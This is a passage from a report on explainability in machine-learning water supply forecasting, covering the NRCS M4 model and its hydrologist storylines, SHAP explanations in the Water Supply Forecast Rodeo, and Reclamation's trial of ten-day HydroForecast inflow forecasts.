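| RegLab report | No | Part of a safety justification | A suitable explanation, plus independent safeguards when stakes are high |

No agency in the table requires every model to be readable. The nuclear regulators come closest, since they prefer simple technology, but mainly so that engineers can analyse failures. They would not accept a three-term formula that nobody had validated. The European Cockpit Association comes closer to demanding mechanistic understanding, since it wants people to be able to understand a system's processing, but this is a comment on a proposal, not a rule.

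EASA's text is the hardest to classify because its position depends heavily on how a certifier interprets the word "valid". If the certifier accepts any explanation that helps a pilot judge the system's advice, EASA's position is close to the view that an explanation should suit its purpose. If the certifier also requires proof that the explanation matches the network's computation, a SHAP chart would need testing that most engineering papers leave out.

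An engineer who cites any of these texts to call a model transparent should therefore name the specific provision and the evidence that the model meets it. Agencies can also write criteria for their own models, as the Natural Resources Conservation Service did for its river forecasts.

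## A case in operation: seasonal water supply forecasts in the western United States

The Natural Resources Conservation Service (NRCS) listed nine requirements for a new river-forecasting model before designing it. The model had to be more accurate than the linear model the agency had used since the early 1990s, cheap to run, and easy to automate. It also had to produce forecasts that hydrologists could easily explain in terms of known physical processes. The result was M4, short for multi-model machine-learning metasystem.

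The NRCS forecasts runoff at nearly 600 places in the American West. On 1 March, for example, it might estimate how much water will flow past a point on a river from April to July. The estimate depends mainly on the water in the snowpack that day and the precipitation since 1 October, which the agency measures at roughly 6 to 24 mountain stations. Such forecasts are possible because much of the summer's water is already in the mountains as snow, even though nobody can predict the weather that far ahead.

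Farmers use the forecasts to plan planting and irrigation, according to NRCS (2025). Reservoir operators use them to decide how much room to leave for floods and how much water to keep for cities, hydropower and fish. USDA estimates that even a modest gain in accuracy can be worth more than $100 million a year in a single river basin.

### Why every forecast needs a storyline

A storyline is a short explanation of why a forecast came out as it did, given the current snow, soil and weather. Fleming, Garen and colleagues (2021) call storylines "mandatory" in *Assessing the new Natural Resources Conservation Service water supply forecast model*.

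Fleming, Vesselinov and Goodbody (2021), in *Augmenting geophysical interpretation of data-driven operational water supply forecast modeling*, give several reasons why forecasters need to understand and explain their forecasts. Forecasters have a professional duty to judge whether a forecast is reliable, and knowing how it relates to physical processes helps them do so. Clients, who often include the general public, want to know why a forecast has risen or fallen since the previous month. On some rivers, a treaty or legal ruling requires the forecasts, so they attract public and even political scrutiny.

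Another reason is that, according to M4's guide, *User Manual* (Fleming, 2023), most water scientists, engineers and managers have little trust in a forecast that nobody can explain physically.

A hydrologist who wants to catch a bad forecast needs a story that correctly describes how the model produced it, but a client might be satisfied by any plausible account of the winter, even one that has little to do with the model's calculation.

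The NRCS does not require a physical simulation. Its older method, principal component regression, is a linear statistical model, and hydrologists have produced storylines with it for decades. M4 keeps much of that method's structure.

### How M4 produces a forecast

A hydrologist starts by choosing a pool of candidate measurements for one river and one forecast date. *Principal component analysis* then combines correlated measurements into an index:

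index = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is a reading's distance from its long-run average, in standard deviations, and each w is a weight. The analysis sets the weights so that the index captures as much of the readings' shared variation as possible. For a snow-fed river, this first index usually measures how wet and snowy the winter has been. If it leaves out something important, such as groundwater, M4 can add a second index with different weights.

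M4 passes the indices to six models:

- a linear regression
- a quantile regression, which estimates chosen points in the range of likely flows, such as the flow with a 10% chance of being too high
- a random forest
- a support vector machine, which fits a curve while ignoring small errors
- two small neural networks of different designs.

A genetic algorithm chooses the inputs separately for each model. It tries many combinations, keeps those that work well, and mixes and alters them to make new ones. M4 then averages the six forecasts and their ranges.

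The designers also built some physical knowledge into M4. A rule prevents the neural networks from lowering the forecast when the index rises, since a heavier snowpack should not reduce runoff if all else is equal. M4 also excludes from the average any model that predicts negative flows, as linear models sometimes do for desert rivers in dry years.

The rule about rising forecasts applies to the index, not to individual readings. If all the weights are positive, a rule for the index also holds for each reading. But a second index can give snow a negative weight, so extra snow may raise one index and lower the other. In that case, the rule alone can't prevent more snow from lowering the forecast.

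### The 2021 test and M4's current status

*Machine Learning Metasystem for Robust Probabilistic Nonlinear Regression* (Fleming and Goodbody, 2019) first described M4's technical design. In the 2021 test, Fleming and colleagues compared M4 with the agency's older model on 20 forecasting problems at 11 sites, using records from 1986 to 2015. They predicted each year with models fitted to the other years. M4's typical error was 13% smaller on average, and R², the share of the variation in flow that the model accounts for, improved by more than 50%.

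The second figure sounds more impressive than it is, because a small gain on a very low score is a large percentage.

| Forecast | R², older model | R², M4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truckee River, 1 April | 0.89 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Gila River, 1 April | 0.62 | 0.76 | 23% |
| Owyhee River, 1 January | 0.14 | 0.43 | 207% |

Over all 20 problems, the average R² rose from 0.46 to 0.59 and the median gain was about 26%, which is still a useful improvement. M4 was also more consistent than any of its six models, each of which did well on some rivers and badly on others.

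During the 2020 season, the agency ran M4 alongside the older model at five sites, issuing test forecasts on the first day of each month from January to April. M4's errors were 10% smaller, but Fleming and colleagues point out that a single season is a sample of one. The agency mainly wanted to find out whether M4 was practical to run and whether hydrologists could explain its forecasts.

In *Using NASA-INSTAAR Satellite Data, with Statistical and AI-Based River Hydrology Models*, Fleming, Rittger and colleagues (2024) later built 220 models for four rivers, including the Gila. M4 generally matched or beat the linear method wherever useful forecasts were possible.

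It is less clear how widely the NRCS now uses M4. In 2023 its manual called M4 an "operational prototype" that would replace the linear model, and a year later the agency was "now transitioning" to it. A 2025 NRCS work statement refers to statistical and machine-learning forecasting methods "in use". *Utah Gets Upgraded Snow Monitoring Systems* (Huntsman, December 2026) reported that the agency was using machine learning to predict how much water Utah's snow would produce.

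Neither of the last two descriptions mentions M4. In September 2026, NRCS's *Publications of the National Water and Climate Center* still listed a technical note for the older forecasting software but none for M4. The agency clearly uses machine learning in its work, and M4 is probably the system involved, but it is unclear how many rivers it forecasts. The agency may also still be developing it, since NASA describes a partnership with the NRCS to use satellite data on snow and groundwater in machine-learning forecasts.

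Anyone can inspect M4's code, which the NRCS published partly to demonstrate "full transparency" in its techniques. The manual distinguishes the code's output from the agency's official forecasts, which staff issue under their own procedures and may or may not base partly on M4. A grower who runs the code can't assume the result matches the official forecast.

### The Gila River forecast of 1 February 2020

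The Gila drains a dry, mountainous part of southwestern New Mexico. On 1 February 2020, M4 forecast that its flow from February to May would be 101% of normal. The candidate inputs were snow and precipitation readings from three stations, and all six models used a single index.

| Reading | % of normal | Models using it |
|---|---|---|
| Silver Creek Divide snow | 156 | 6 of 6 |
| Silver Creek Divide precipitation | 113 | 0 |
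| Signal Peak snow | 0 | 1 |
| Signal Peak precipitation | 117 | 4 |
| Lookout Mountain snow | 15 | 3 |
| Lookout Mountain precipitation | 107 | 3 |

Fleming and colleagues treat the last column as a "popular vote" on which inputs matter most. They also plot the average relationship between the index and the river's flow. The curve rises steeply in wet winters but flattens in dry ones. A straight line fitted to the wet years would predict negative flow if extended far enough toward dry conditions.

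Their storyline starts with precipitation, which was slightly above normal throughout the basin. It made the soil wetter and built up snow at Silver Creek Divide, the highest and northernmost station, and both effects raised the forecast. Very low snow at Signal Peak in the south and Lookout Mountain in the east lowered the forecast back to near normal.

Some of this came from M4 and some from the hydrologists' own knowledge.

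| Part of the explanation | Source |
|---|---|
| Which readings each model used | M4 |
| Flow responds less to the index in dry winters | M4's plotted curve |
| Wetter soil raised the forecast | The hydrologists; soil moisture was not an input |
| Some stations had little snow because the precipitation fell as rain | The hydrologists, who say "presumably"; temperature was not an input |
| The curve flattens because dry ground and aquifers take up meltwater first | The hydrologists' knowledge of desert rivers |

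The hydrologists' additions are reasonable. Evaporation also takes a larger share of the water in dry years, which would help to flatten the curve. Fleming and colleagues roughly compared M4's curve with independent research as well. A preliminary fit suggested that runoff changes by about 2% for each 1% change in precipitation, consistent with other estimates for the Colorado Basin. However, these points explain the river's behavior, and M4 could have learned the same curve from 30 winters of data whatever the reason for its shape.

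The flat end of such a curve also depends on the few very dry winters in the record. This mattered in practice in 2026, when NRCS's *Record low April 1 snowpack across western US* (2026) warned that flows in many basins would probably approach or fall below their historical minimums. NRCS Idaho (2026) encouraged water users to consider the drier part of the forecast range, including the flow that a river has a 90% chance of exceeding, as well as the middle. This advice is probably more useful than a storyline to a grower facing conditions at the edge of the record.

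### Did low snow at Signal Peak lower the forecast?

The votes only weakly support this part of the story, because the random forest was the only model that used snow at Signal Peak. A different reading there would have left the other five forecasts unchanged.

M4's published weights show how this works. The percentages in the table don't show how unusual each reading was, so suppose the readings were this many standard deviations from average:

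- Silver Creek Divide snow: 1.2 above
- Signal Peak precipitation: 0.4 above
- Lookout Mountain precipitation: 0.2 above
- Signal Peak snow: 0.9 below
- Lookout Mountain snow: 1.1 below.

The linear regression used only Silver Creek Divide snow and Signal Peak precipitation. Its index would be

0.71 × 1.2 + 0.71 × 0.4 ≈ 1.1

which indicates a wet winter. The random forest combined Silver Creek Divide snow with Lookout Mountain precipitation and Signal Peak snow, so its index would be

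0.60 × 1.2 + 0.54 × 0.2 − 0.60 × 0.9 ≈ 0.3

which is close to average. With average snow at Signal Peak, the random forest's index would rise to 0.8. If the missing snow lowered that model's forecast by 30 percentage points, it lowered M4's average by only 5.

Lookout Mountain is a better candidate. Three other models used its snow reading, so the same effect in each of them would lower the average by 15 points. One of the neural networks used the same two inputs as the linear regression, and both inputs were above normal, so no low reading could have lowered either forecast. The explanation is therefore plausible for low snow in general, but it overstates Signal Peak's role in M4's calculation.

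The story doesn't show how M4 reached 101%, but someone could defend it as an account of the basin. Snow at Signal Peak probably rises and falls with snow at Lookout Mountain, so a low reading at one carries information about the other, which a hydrologist may find helpful. The same disagreement arises over conditional SHAP values, which can give a share of a prediction to an input that the model never uses.

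The votes also need careful interpretation. The genetic algorithm includes a penalty that makes each model keep several inputs, so that it can still produce a forecast if a sensor breaks. An input may therefore receive a vote partly because it is a useful backup. An input that affects the river, as precipitation at Silver Creek Divide surely does, may receive no votes because other readings already supply the same information. Pernat and colleagues similarly found that different types of model favoured different inputs for the same basin.

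The weights are even less informative about the river. When an index combines two standardised inputs that tend to rise and fall together, their weights are always equal, at 1/√2 (about 0.71), even if one input predicts the flow much better than the other. This is because the analysis that sets the weights doesn't use the flow record.

The hydrologists could have tested the story directly by replacing the Signal Peak snow reading with its average and running M4 again, then doing the same for Lookout Mountain. Fleming and colleagues don't report such a test or the six separate forecasts. They also don't give the river's actual flow that spring, so their account doesn't show whether 101% was close.

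### A storyline with a hidden baseline

The other storyline that Fleming and colleagues describe in detail is for the Deschutes River in Oregon, where porous volcanic rock stores much groundwater and keeps the flow steady. On 1 January 2020, M4 forecast an April to July flow of 71% of normal. Precipitation at one station, used by five of the six models, was only 49% of normal. The river's December flow, used by all six, was 74% of normal.

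The explanation was that groundwater had brought the forecast up to 71% despite the dry start to winter. This has better support than the Signal Peak story, because every model used the December flow, and hydrologists already knew that groundwater sustains the river. But a flow of 74% is below normal, so it probably lowered the forecast compared with an average year. It raised the forecast only relative to one based on snow and precipitation alone.

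Both statements can be true, as with two SHAP charts that use different baselines. A client who hears only that groundwater "brought up" the forecast might wrongly conclude that groundwater was plentiful.

### Why the developers left out deep learning

M4's neural networks are small. Its developers considered deep learning, which uses much larger networks with many layers, but doubted that people could interpret such models quickly and easily enough for routine forecasting. They also knew of nobody who had tested deep learning on seasonal water supply forecasts, and thought it could require expensive hardware and might need more data than these rivers' records contain. A typical record covers about 30 years and grows by one value a year.

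Fleming and colleagues say they were not criticising deep learning in general. Their doubt about interpreting deep networks is a judgement and does not come from a failed attempt to write storylines for one. That judgement seems reasonable for an agency that has to explain hundreds of forecasts at the start of a month.

The objection about data has become weaker, because a network can learn from many rivers at once. A forecasting contest soon provided an example.

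### The Water Supply Forecast Rodeo

The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs many of the West's dams and canals, launched the contest in October 2023. The agency's *Water Supply Forecast Rodeo* (2023) page lists better explainability among the contest's aims, along with accuracy and a clearer description of uncertainty. Entrants had to give low, middle and high estimates of the seasonal flow at 26 sites. They first tested their models on past years and then ran them live during the 2024 season.

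Moshontz and Qi report in *Meet the winners of the Forecast and Final Prize Stages* that the contest attracted 540 participants. Four of the five overall winners used methods that add together many decision trees. The second-place team trained a four-layer neural network on all the sites together and on artificially varied copies of the data. A neural network could therefore compete on accuracy despite the short record at each site.

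A separate track offered $75,000 for explaining forecasts. Entrants wrote short summaries like those forecasting agencies publish for water managers. The winning summaries generally showed how the forecast and its main inputs had changed over the season and compared them with past years. SHAP was a popular way to show the importance of each input.

Christoph Molnar, the statistician who defends imperfect explanation methods, won first prize in this track and came fourth overall. He used SHAP charts to address three questions: why the forecast differed from the historical average, why it had changed since the previous forecast, and why its range was wide or narrow. NRCS clients often ask why a forecast has changed.

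To explain the range, Molnar applied Shapley values to the difference between the high and low estimates. If this year's snow adds 30 units to the high estimate and 10 to the low one, it adds 20 to the width of the range, because Shapley's linearity condition allows one contribution to be subtracted from the other. A manager can then see which readings make the forecast less certain, which an ordinary SHAP chart doesn't show.

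Other winners adapted SHAP in different ways. The second-place entrant compared each input's share with its average share in past years. The third-place entrant put the charts for two successive forecasts side by side, along with each reading as a percentage of normal. An entrant who combined up to 12 models showed what some of the individual models contributed, which would have helped in checking the Gila story.

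A panel of technical experts judged the summaries on usefulness, clarity, rigour and innovation. Moshontz and Qi don't describe any experiment with water managers or check of the SHAP values against the models' behaviour. So although the experts evidently liked the winning summaries, the prizes are weak evidence that the summaries improve decisions. The winning charts also depend on how their makers treated missing inputs.

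The neural-network team is not among the track's five winners, but the track was optional, so the team's absence is weak evidence about whether anyone could explain its model.

M4's developers restricted their models so that hydrologists could plot them, while most contest entrants, including the winners, built more flexible models and explained them afterwards.

### Reclamation's trial of a forecasting service

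Reclamation has since begun a trial of forecasts that don't need a seasonal storyline. *Reclamation taps AI in bid to improve water forecasts* (Yachnin, September 2025) reported a $680,000 contract with the company Upstream Tech, whose machine-learning service, HydroForecast, predicts how much water will flow into reservoirs over the next ten days.

By December the forecasts were running for 20 sites in 13 basins. Read, Frans and colleagues plan to evaluate them over two years (*Integration and Evaluation of Operational Machine Learning Hydrological Forecasts in Reclamation Regions*, 2025). Uses of the forecasts include flood control, hydropower scheduling and deciding when staff need to be at work.

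A ten-day forecast is much easier to judge by its record than a seasonal one. Reclamation can compare each forecast with the actual inflow within two weeks. It can collect hundreds of comparisons at each site in a year, while the NRCS gets only one April to July flow from each river. Reclamation's comparisons are not independent, because forecasts on successive days cover much of the same weather, and they will include few severe floods. But the trial should show fairly quickly how the service performs in ordinary conditions.

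The one prominent example so far came in December 2025, when a series of storms brought heavy rain to the Pacific Northwest. Read and colleagues report that, a week ahead, the service predicted more inflow than one reservoir could store. Upstream Tech's *Integrating and evaluating AI forecasts for Bureau of Reclamation* (2026) also states that the forecasts allowed operators to manage spillways in advance and protect the public. This is the vendor's account of its own product, and one success doesn't show how often the service misses a flood or predicts one that never comes. The two-year evaluation can measure how often each error occurs.

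### Did M4 refute the black-box reputation of machine learning?

Fleming and colleagues wrote that their results contradicted this reputation. ACT-IAC's *Operational water supply forecasting for western US rivers*, an entry in a list of government uses of AI, repeats the claim.

For the Gila forecast, the claim is largely right about M4. Each model had only one index as its input, so even a neural network or a random forest could be drawn as a curve on a graph. With the weights and all six curves, a patient engineer could calculate each index, read off each forecast and average them. Fleming and colleagues published only the average of the six curves, which isn't enough to do this, but the individual curves would be easy to plot.

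This makes M4 a better example of Rudin's advice to use readable models than of explaining a black box. The machine-learning methods did not have to be opaque, because the developers gave them so few inputs. A model with one index can be plotted as a curve, and a model with two, like half of M4's models for the Deschutes, can be plotted as a surface. With ten indices, nobody could draw the whole relationship, and a network that takes in a year of daily weather would be even harder to plot. M4 therefore shows that a machine-learning model need not be a black box, but it doesn't show that people can understand larger models.

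The storylines are weaker evidence than the curves. Fleming and colleagues report that straightforward physical explanations were readily apparent in every live test, but they both developed M4 and judged the explanations, and they knew each forecast before explaining it. The Gila readings ranged from 0% to 156% of normal, so a skilled hydrologist could have explained many different results. For example, the deep snow at the highest station could have explained a forecast of 130%, and the bare ground at Signal Peak could have explained a forecast of 70%.

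The NRCS could test this cheaply by showing hydrologists the readings from past winters with either M4's real forecast or one altered by 30 percentage points, without telling them which. If the hydrologists wrote equally convincing storylines for both, a storyline would be little use for catching a bad forecast, however much clients liked it. If they often objected to the altered forecasts, the agency would have good evidence that its storyline requirement helps prevent mistakes.
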